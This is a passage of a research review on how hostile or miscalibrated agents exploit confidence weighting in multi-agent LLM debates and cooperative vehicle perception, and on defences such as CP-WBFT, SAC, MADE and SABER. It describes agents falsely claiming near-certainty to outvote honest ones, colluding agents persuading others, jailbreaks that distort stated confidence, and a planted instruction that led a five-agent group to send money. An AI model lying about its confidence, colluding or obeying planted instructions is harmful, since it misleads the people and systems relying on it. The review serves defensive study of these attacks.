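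Three copies of a small model, Mistral-7B, debated for three rounds on five sets of 100 questions. Average accuracy was 53% without any confidence signal and 55% with the better of the two real measures. Yoffe and colleagues also tried an oracle, an artificial measure based on which answers were actually right. It raised accuracy to 57% when applied through the prompt and to 67% when applied through attention. Since accurate confidence improves the results, falsified confidence would probably do similar harm. In the example above, an agent that reported an uncertainty of 0.01 while the other two had 0.4 would get 95% of the attention.

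### One claim of 99% against five of 70%

Neither system uses the rule that would be best for honest agents. Suppose a question has two possible answers that are equally likely at the start, and each agent is right as often as it claims, independently of the others. An agent that claims a probability p then multiplies the odds of its answer by p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each vote has a weight of

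log(p / (1 − p)).

No other rule picks the right answer more often under these assumptions. Like inverse-variance fusion for sensors, the rule uses every claimed precision without checking it.

In an invented example, several honest agents agree on the right answer, and each reports a confidence of 0.70, which gives it a weight of 0.85. One hostile agent reports a confidence of 0.99 in the wrong answer and gets a weight of 4.60.

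| Honest agents | Their total weight | Weight of the liar | Probability the group gives the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.24 | 4.60 | 41% |
| 6 | 5.08 | 4.60 | 62% |

Without the liar, the five honest agents would give the right answer a probability of 98.6%. With the liar, the group chooses the wrong answer. Six honest agents would outweigh the liar, but only narrowly. If the liar raises its claimed confidence to 0.999, it outweighs eight honest agents, and at exactly 1 its weight is infinite.

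A designer can cap the confidence used to weight each agent's answer. With a cap of 0.9, the lying agent outweighs two honest agents but not three. Like the floor on sensor variances, the cap also gives too little weight to an honest agent that is right 99% of the time.

The rule's assumptions can also fail when all the agents are honest. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and the rule would then count one mistake several times, as if each repeat were independent evidence.

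### Which numbers the receiver can check

An agent can state any level of confidence, regardless of how uncertain it is. Token probabilities are harder to falsify, but only if the receiver or a trusted operator runs the sender's model, because a sender that runs its own model can report false values. Yoffe and colleagues used open models partly because closed ones may not reveal token probabilities.

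Even accurately measured token probabilities may not reveal an attack, because they indicate how predictable the words are given everything in the model's prompt. If an attacker has inserted a false document into that prompt, the model may copy the falsehood and assign its words very high probability.

The receiver can ask the same question several times and measure how often the sender's answers agree, without access to the sender's model. This would expose an agent that is guessing. But a hostile agent can give the same false answer every time, and it would then look more reliable than an honest agent that is unsure.

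Who owns the agents therefore matters a good deal, because a company that runs all its own can at least measure their token probabilities. In *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025) consider agents that belong to different organisations, which often have no common authority to verify identities and cannot freely share their logs. They also warn that colluding agents may outvote an honest minority.

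### What hostile agents do to a debate

The early results were bad. *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (2024) reports debates among three copies of Qwen 1.5 14B, one of them an adversary that argued for wrong answers. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the results were:

| Round | Average accuracy of the two honest agents | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.6% | 59.0% |
| 2 | 54.8% | 47.0% |
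| 3 | 44.7% | 35.8% |

The adversary has one vote in three, and in the first round that vote leaves the majority's accuracy about six points below that of the average honest agent. Most of the later damage comes from persuasion, since the honest agents' own accuracy falls 20 points between the first round and the third. A better way of counting the final votes could not recover those points. According to Liu and colleagues, single adversaries in this study lowered the accuracy of three-agent debates by 10 to nearly 40 points, depending on the dataset.

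Wiesmeier, Busch and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* that the outcome can depend heavily on a few words of instruction. They asked a leader agent for the pressure loss in a water pipe. Its only advisor insisted on a false friction formula, which gives 0.125 pascals instead of the correct 0.32. Both agents ran on GPT-4o mini.

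When the leader's instructions included a warning about misleading advice, it rejected the false formula in 47% of runs. Without the warning, it accepted the formula every time. Saying that the advisor had been wrong before raised the rejection rate to 63%, and dropping the request for concise replies raised it to as much as 87%. Wiesmeier and colleagues suggest that a leader free to write at length more often solves the problem itself before considering the advice. They count any answer other than the advisor's as a rejection, so these rates do not measure how often the leader was right. The experiment also had no honest advisor, so it could not test whether a leader told to expect bad advice would also reject good advice.

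Newer models resist much better. Liu and colleagues ran debates with five agents and one orchestrator, and replaced the instructions of one, two or three agents. They counted how often an attack turned a correct final answer into a wrong one:

| Behaviour of the hostile agents | One hostile agent | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All push the same wrong answer | 14.8% | 17.0% | 28.3% |
| Each picks its own wrong answer | 7.5% | 11.3% | 11.3% |
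| Each tells different agents different things | not reported | not reported | 5.7% |

These figures are for GPT-4o. With three colluding agents, the rate was only 6.9% for GPT-5 and 3.3% for GPT-6 Astra. The samples are small because the test had 100 questions and excluded those the group got wrong without an attack. GPT-4o's rate is based on 15 of 53 questions, and GPT-6 Astra's on 2 of 61. Even so, the difference between the oldest and newest models is too large to be due to chance.

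The classic Byzantine behaviour, shown in the last row of the table, did the least damage to the answers. Inconsistent lies seem to weaken one another, while three agents that repeat the same lie appear to confirm it independently.

In sensor fusion, three false readings out of five would defeat a median, but attacks that misled three of five agents usually failed here because the orchestrator weighs the agents' evidence instead of counting their votes. In one case, forged documents led three of the five agents to answer "Clarke". The orchestrator still chose the correct answer, "Clauser", which a majority vote would have rejected. However, this design makes the orchestrator a single point of failure. When Liu and colleagues compromised it, every attack succeeded.

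They also report that at most 3.26% of honest agents with a correct answer switched to a wrong one during the debate, far fewer than the 2024 results suggest. But an agent can lose confidence without switching. In one example, two honest agents began with the correct answer, "Avatar", while three colluding agents insisted on "Endgame". After the debate, one honest agent called the question inconclusive, the other called it ambiguous, and the orchestrator chose "Endgame". An underconfidence attack has this effect, which may not be included in a count of agents that switched to a wrong answer.

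Agreement can be misleading as well. In another test, a user asked only for a change of address, but an attacker had planted an instruction that led the agents to a file demanding a payment. An agent working alone read the file but did not pay. In a group of five, two agents at first recommended paying, and after the debate all five did, so the orchestrator sent the money. Confidence measured by agreement among the agents would have been highest just before the payment.

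### False confidence from an honest agent

An attacker can distort an agent's stated confidence without controlling the agent, by altering the text it receives. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studies small changes to the input and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to override a model's training. Both kinds of attack significantly distorted the models' stated confidence and could also affect their answers.

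The paper also finds that most of the countermeasures tested were ineffective or made things worse. In a group, the honest agent would pass the distorted number on in good faith, so removing dishonest agents would not help.

### A Byzantine defence without a liar

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, propose a defence called CP-WBFT that weights agents by confidence. One version asks each agent to state its confidence. The other uses a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations:

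1. Average the activations of one layer over all the tokens of the answer.
2. Compress the result from about 4,096 numbers to 256.
3. Apply a logistic regression, trained on answers already marked right or wrong, to estimate the probability that this answer is right.

Each agent then adopts the answer of any neighbour more confident than itself. After that, the group chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and the number of supporters matters only in a tie.

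Zheng and colleagues tested this on groups of seven agents, six of them Byzantine. Classical protocols work only when fewer than a third of agents are Byzantine. When every agent was connected to every other, average accuracy rose with the probe from 14.3% to 100% on both grade-school mathematics and a test of safety judgement. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) cites the method as the most directly comparable earlier work and notes its reported reliability at high fault rates.

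In the test of stated confidence, however, the six "Byzantine" agents were only weaker models trying to answer correctly. They ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the honest agent ran on GPT-4o mini. All seven agents together averaged 70% accuracy on the mathematics questions before any discussion, so the six Byzantine ones must have averaged at least 65%, even if the honest agent was always right. The test therefore included no attacker, let alone one who knew the rule. The tests also used only ten questions per task, which Zheng and colleagues had picked to separate strong models from weak ones.

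In the tests with the probe, the initial accuracy of 14.3% is about one in seven, which is consistent with one agent that is always right and six that are always wrong. The method could recover because its rule nearly ignores the number of supporters, so one confident agent can beat six others. The same rule lets one liar who claims 1.0 beat six honest agents who claim 0.95. Under the log-odds rule, the six honest agents would outweigh a liar who claimed 0.99.

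Stated confidence did much worse than the probe even without a liar. With stated confidence, accuracy on the safety questions rose only from 25.7% to 30.0% in the fully connected group and fell from 20.0% to 8.6% in a tree-shaped network. The probe correctly classified between 84% and 95% of individual answers, depending on the model and the task. But it needs access to the activations, so a receiver cannot apply it to an agent that somebody else runs. An operator could apply it to its own agents, though the experiments do not show whether it would detect a deliberate falsehood. Carlini and Wagner defeated an image detector that also relied on a network's internal activations.

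### Scoring the answer instead of the sender

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) ran the missing test in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*. Their adversary sent CP-WBFT answers from a weak model and always claimed a confidence of 1.0, which is the simplest way to exploit the rule.

They also built an alternative, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), which ignores the sender's confidence. In each round, every agent does the following:

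1. It uses its own model to score each neighbour's answer from 0 to 1, and scores its own answer in the same way.
2. It looks at the neighbours that scored lower than itself and discards up to F of the lowest, where F is the number of unreliable neighbours that the designer allows for.
3. It revises its answer after reading the remaining ones with their scores.

This adapts the trimmed mean to text, except that SAC discards only the answers that look worst to the receiver.

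The table shows the average accuracy of the strong honest agents before and after six rounds, in groups of seven where every agent received messages from all the others. Each test had one hostile agent among the seven, except the last, which had three.

| Test | Strong model | With CP-WBFT | With SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, 100 problems | GPT-4o mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
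| Common sense, 30 questions | GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

When one agent in seven falsely claimed certainty, GPT-5's score fell from 85% to 17%. Better models don't prevent this, because CP-WBFT makes an agent adopt a more confident neighbour's answer without judging it. CP-WBFT did less badly in a sparser network on the common-sense and AIME tests, where strong agents scored 39% and 18% respectively. Zheng and colleagues had found that connecting every agent to every other worked best, but this also lets a dishonest agent reach all the others directly.

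These results apply to the version with stated confidence, at least for the closed GPT models, whose activations outsiders cannot read. They do not show that the probe would fail the same way.

SAC prevents most of the damage, but the strong agents ended slightly less accurate than they began in all of the five tests except MATH-500, so they would have done better alone in those four. The weaker honest agents benefited more, rising from 26% to 34% on the 100 competition problems and from 67% to 72% on AIME. SAC also requires many model calls. Each agent calls its model once at the start and twice in each round, so seven agents make 91 calls per question over six rounds.

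Lee and colleagues prove that, in a sufficiently connected network, a reliable agent keeps only answers that score at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from any reliable agent. A false answer can still pass if the receiver's model scores it highly enough. In the experiments, the adversary replayed stored answers from a weak model and attached a false confidence, which SAC does not use. This attack exploited the weakness of CP-WBFT but was not adapted to SAC. An adaptive attacker would search for wrong answers that score well. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only this adversarial behaviour, and they warn that an overconfident honest agent may score correct answers too low and discard them.

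Agents can also be weighted by their records. In *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models* (2025), each model sets its peers' weights based on the quality of their responses and their past trustworthiness, and revises them after each round. A new agent cannot just claim a good record, but it can earn one by answering easy questions correctly before giving a false answer to an important one. The system must also know which past answers were right. Lee and colleagues point out that the protocol relies on a leader and must hold a resource-intensive new election whenever the leader is Byzantine.

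### What researchers list as open problems

In *Position*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that groups of language models need uncertainty measures with probabilistic guarantees, for each agent and for the whole system. They discuss collusion, poisoned data and jailbreaks as threats, and note that adversaries can exploit one agent's overconfident errors and spread them through a group. They propose monitoring the system while it runs and recording the source of each piece of information along with an uncertainty estimate. They do not consider that an attacker might falsify this estimate.

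Oh, Park and colleagues, in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, argue that research should move from single questions to agents that interact with users and tools. They name four technical challenges:

- choosing an uncertainty estimator
- handling the uncertainty of different kinds of entities
- modelling how uncertainty changes during an interaction
- building more detailed benchmarks

The list does not include hostile participants. A lying agent could count as another kind of entity, but its stated uncertainty would have to be treated differently from that of an honest agent or a noisy tool, because the liar chooses it to influence the receiver.

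## Why uncertainty estimation and adversarial robustness are seldom studied together

Oh and colleagues leave hostile participants off their list of open problems, and other research leaves them out too. Huang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had used uncertainty estimation to make collaborative detectors more robust to attacks. Their claim covers only collaborative detectors, and even for those it needs some qualification.

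### How much joint work exists

Researchers have studied uncertainty estimation and adversarial robustness together in single models. They have used dropout variance to look for attacks since 2017, and Bao and colleagues list methods that combine conformal prediction with random noise, formal verification or adversarial training. *Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* (2023) reports coverage and set size on clean, noisy and worst-case inputs. On the worst-case inputs, ordinary conformal prediction fell below its target coverage, while a smoothed version far exceeded the target and produced large sets. *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) tests conformal prediction with three popular defences under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks.

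Researchers have also studied uncertainty estimation and adversarial robustness together in some multi-agent settings. Those working on shared calibration data examine coverage when participants lie, and engineers have studied false readings in power grids for over a decade. The two topics are seldom combined for systems that use a neural network to merge messages during operation, as connected vehicles do.

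Even there, Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *MADE*, had used a tool from uncertainty estimation two years before Huang and colleagues. Their method checks each neighbour separately:

1. The receiving car detects objects alone, then again with one neighbour's features added.
2. It computes two losses. One measures how far its own boxes moved or lost confidence, and the other measures how unusual the change in the merged features looks.
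3. It compares each loss with losses recorded earlier from honest neighbours. If 19 of 1,000 recorded losses were at least as large, the p-value is 20/1,001, or 2%.
4. It removes the neighbour if either p-value is at most 2.5% or both are at most 5%.

Conformal prediction's exchangeability assumption is easier to justify in this test than in a prediction interval. An honest neighbour's losses are exchangeable with the recorded ones, so the car will seldom flag it as an attacker. An attacker's losses need not be exchangeable, because the test is designed to detect that difference. The guarantee therefore limits false alarms, but not the number of attackers the test misses. On V2X-Sim, average precision was only 1.27% lower than with a defence that was told which neighbours were malicious.

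*GCP* (2025) applies similar tests to all neighbours together and states that they keep the share of accusations that are false within a target, regardless of how the tests depend on one another. In general, this holds only when the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence. Otherwise, with five neighbours, the share can be up to 2.3 times the target.

Other defences estimate trust with Bayesian methods, as MATE does. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a weakness in pooling the evidence about an agent. Suppose an agent reports ten objects in each of 20 frames and lies about the same one every time. If each report counts once and trust starts at 0.5, as in the earlier MATE example, pooled trust ends at 181/202, or about 0.90. Trust based only on the reports of the false object would be 1/22, or about 0.05.

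Liu and colleagues' method, SABER, keeps a separate estimate for each suspicious pair of agent and object, and the agent's overall trust cannot exceed the lowest one. On OPV2V, a simulated driving dataset, SABER raised the AUC for identifying attackers by up to 0.427 over MATE. SABER compares an agent's report with those of other agents, and the comparison has zero weight when the others provide no evidence either way. SABER therefore cannot help at the junction, where only the second car can see the pedestrian. The study also excludes attackers that hide an object by claiming the object was out of view.

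Attackers can also exploit confidence estimates. In Where2comm, cars save bandwidth by sharing only the regions of the map that matter most for detection. The receiver requests regions where it needs help and multiplies each message's weight by the sender's confidence. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *GLST* that an attacker can place false features in regions where the receiver is uncertain, so that the system selects and amplifies them. Their defence, which scores each neighbour in three ways, kept average precision at 69 with four attackers, although a detection needed an overlap of only 0.3 to count as correct.

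All of these defences, like the one by Yu and colleagues, estimate how far to trust a sender. TUQCP instead estimates how far a detected box may be from the real object, but Huang and colleagues tested it only against attacks that ignored this estimate. Huang and colleagues' claim seems right if it refers to the uncertainty of the detections, and the 2026 defences do not fill that gap.

The gap between the two fields may be closing. GuardAI, a European project that runs until September 2027, is developing adversarial defences and robust uncertainty estimates in one toolkit. *Multi-Partner Project* (Savva, Demirel et al., 2026) reports promising results for the uncertainty methods on attacked images, though these come from single models rather than vehicles sharing data.

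### Separate literatures

*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) reviews five aims of trustworthy AI, including robustness and uncertainty estimation. For every pair of aims, it gives examples of methods for one that harm the other, and it calls the research "siloed". *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) finds work on multi-agent security scattered across seven fields, from game theory to distributed systems, but uncertainty estimation is not one of them. Both authors argue for more integration, so these are informed opinions rather than counts of publications.

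The references in Huang and colleagues' paper are more concrete evidence. They include Feinman and colleagues and Smith and Gal on detecting attacks through uncertainty, but not Carlini and Wagner, Grosse and colleagues, or Ledda and colleagues, who showed how attackers can defeat such methods.

The suggestion that the broken detectors discouraged later researchers is an inference, and the evidence for it is weak. Carlini and Wagner themselves recommended more work on randomisation, and research on single models continued. Researchers in collaborative detection seem to have been unaware of the failures rather than discouraged by them.

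A better documented reason is that the two fields make different assumptions, which appear in their definitions. Cresswell defines adversarial examples by the worst case, but defines conformal coverage under the assumption that the data are exchangeable. *Collaborative Multi-Object Tracking with Conformal Uncertainty Propagation* (2023) makes the stronger assumption that the data are drawn independently from one source. It then passes each detection's uncertainty to a filter that predicts where the object will go next, so a false uncertainty estimate would also distort the predicted path.

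Average-case and worst-case measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. Suppose a car's prediction intervals contain the true value at 90 of 100 junctions, and an attacker makes them fail at the two where a pedestrian is hidden. Coverage falls by at most two percentage points, so someone interested in typical error would hardly notice, while someone interested in the worst case would call the system broken.

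### Is a wrong estimate hard to define?

Ledda and colleagues point out that there is no true value of uncertainty to compare an estimate against. One wrong answer does not refute a stated confidence of 90%, so it is unclear what an attacker should aim for on a single input. This difficulty may have kept researchers from studying uncertainty estimation and adversarial robustness together, but that is an inference.

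For intervals, the difficulty mostly disappears. The evaluator knows the true position y, and can let the attacker maximise the conformal score from the distance example,

|y − ŷ| / σ.

The attack succeeds when the score exceeds the calibrated threshold. In an underconfidence attack, the attacker maximises σ instead. Success is harder to define for this attack because a wider interval around the same prediction still contains the true value, but the evaluator can report how much the intervals widened.

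### What the tests would cost

A 25-step attack on an estimator that needs 30 dropout passes per estimate takes 750 passes per input. If two of five neighbours are attackers, there are ten possible pairs to test. If there could be anywhere from one to five attackers, there are 31 possible groups.

This amount of computation is manageable for tests done in advance. Li and colleagues measured 27 milliseconds per merged detection, so 750 passes would take about 20 seconds per frame. A test set of 1,000 frames would take 5.6 hours for one pair and 56 hours for all ten. Computing the gradients might triple that to a week on one graphics processor. Researchers can also sample the groups, as Zhao and colleagues did when they picked one malicious neighbour at random for each test.

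Huang and colleagues avoided dropout and ensembles because both require more computation. That doesn't explain why they didn't attack their own single-pass estimate, σ, since doing so would have taken about as much computation as the attacks they ran.

A newer kind of attack may reduce the computation further. *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a network once to produce the altered features, after which each frame takes about two milliseconds. Training took 1,000 updates. Even with 30 dropout passes per update, training would take 30,000 passes, compared with 750,000 for searching separately on 1,000 frames. However, the network was trained to hide objects, and whether the same approach can lower an uncertainty estimate is an open question.

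### Datasets and scores

The common driving datasets contain no attacks, so each group of researchers creates its own, which makes results hard to compare. On V2X-Sim, for example, Zhao and colleagues used ten steps and size limits between 0.05 and 0.2, while Huang and colleagues used 25 steps and a size limit of 0.5. Shared software for generating attacks would be more useful than adding ready-made attacks to the datasets, which would help little because an adaptive attack has to target the particular estimator under test. Wang and colleagues have published code that fixes the size limit and the attacker's goal, so that any difference in damage comes from the search method.

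The usual scores are also easy to misread. Huang and colleagues present a lower negative log-likelihood as a sign of narrower intervals, but a wider interval can lower it too. If a box is wrong by 2 m, the variance head's loss, which differs from the negative log-likelihood only by a constant, is 48.4 for a predicted σ of 0.2 m and 1.2 for a σ of 2 m. The second estimate is better because its σ matches the size of the error. An evaluator who expects a defence to reduce uncertainty under attack may therefore mark down an estimator that correctly reports higher uncertainty.

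Smaller prediction sets are more useful when coverage stays the same, but an overconfidence attack also makes sets smaller, so average set size alone would make the attack look like an improvement.

Even the word "coverage" has two meanings. Savva and colleagues report 96% coverage for conformal prediction, where higher is better. For another method, they count coverage of at most 5% on attacked images as a success, apparently because coverage there means the share of inputs that the model answers instead of rejecting.

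### Should authentication come first?

Some engineers would say that combining uncertainty estimation with adversarial robustness is unnecessary. Digital signatures can keep out unauthorized senders and show whether anyone altered a message in transit. Redundant sensors can outvote one that gives false readings, and filters such as MADE can exclude agents that send false data. If these measures worked, the remaining data would be trustworthy, and ordinary uncertainty estimates would be valid and have narrower intervals than robust ones.

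A cryptographic signature shows only who sent a message. Hallyburton and Pajic stress that cryptographic keys cannot stop an insider who already holds valid ones. Wang and colleagues consider an authenticated vehicle whose software an attacker has taken over. *CP-Guard+* (2025) shows that an insider's altered features can look almost identical to normal ones.

Neither redundancy nor a comparison with the receiver's own view helps at the junction. MADE's first loss, for example, counts only boxes that the receiver had already detected alone. Its second loss might detect unnatural features, but an attacker can train against that kind of check. Wang and colleagues trained their attack to imitate ordinary features and tested it against LUCIA, a defence designed to detect outlying ones. The attack still removed about 33% of the targeted objects, compared with 2% without the imitation.

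An uncertainty estimate can account for an unidentified insider. Suppose honest cars miss a hidden pedestrian 1% of the time, and 2% of authenticated cars are compromised and always omit the pedestrian from their messages. The chance that a message omits a pedestrian who is there is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 3%, whereas calibration on honest data would give 1%. The 2% is difficult to estimate, though, and would be too low at junctions that attackers favour.

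Authentication should still come first because it keeps the share of compromised cars small. The uncertainty estimate then has to account for the compromised cars that remain.

### What a joint evaluation would measure

An adequate evaluation would report accuracy, coverage and set size (or interval width) together, under each of these conditions:

- no attack
- random noise of the same size as the attack
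- an attack on the prediction alone
- an attack designed to make the set or interval miss the true answer
- an attack designed to enlarge the set or interval

In the last two, the attacker should know how the estimator works and target it directly. The evaluator should state whether the calibration data were clean or attacked, because calibrating on the same attack can restore coverage that a real system would lose.

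The noise condition tests the attack itself. Wang and colleagues tested systems that let cars with different sensors share features. On two of them, the usual form of PGD did less damage than random noise because its steps were too small for the most important features. Even after they corrected this and allowed 500 steps, PGD lowered one system's average precision only to 13.6, while their trained attack lowered it to 6.3. A defence tested only against PGD may therefore look much stronger than it is.

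The evaluator should repeat the tests with different shares of attackers, including more than the method is designed to tolerate. A study by He and colleagues found that defences which did well against one attacker degraded severely against four, even though the four acted independently. Coordinated attackers could do more harm, so they need a separate test. The evaluator should also report results for a car that uses only its own sensors.

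For object detection, the evaluator must also decide which objects count toward coverage. Suppose there are 100 objects, an attacker hides 20, and the intervals for 72 of the remaining 80 contain the object's true position. Coverage is 90% among the detected objects but 72% among all 100, so reporting only the first figure would conceal the effect of hiding objects, which is the most dangerous attack.

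Attacks should also last long enough to affect driving. Liu and colleagues cite a tracker that runs 30 times a second and drops an object only after 60 consecutive misses, so an attacker has to hide the object for two seconds. Tests on isolated frames cannot show whether an attack could do this. The evaluator should also test the version of the model that will run in the car. Savva and colleagues note that adversarial training becomes much less effective when engineers compress a model's parameters from 32 bits to 8.

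All of this requires more data than some existing studies used. If each scene counts as one independent case, as before, a measured coverage of 90% on V2X-Sim's ten test scenes has a standard error of 9.5 points. Distinguishing 90% from 85% by two standard errors would require 144 test scenes, and V2X-Sim has only 100 scenes in total.
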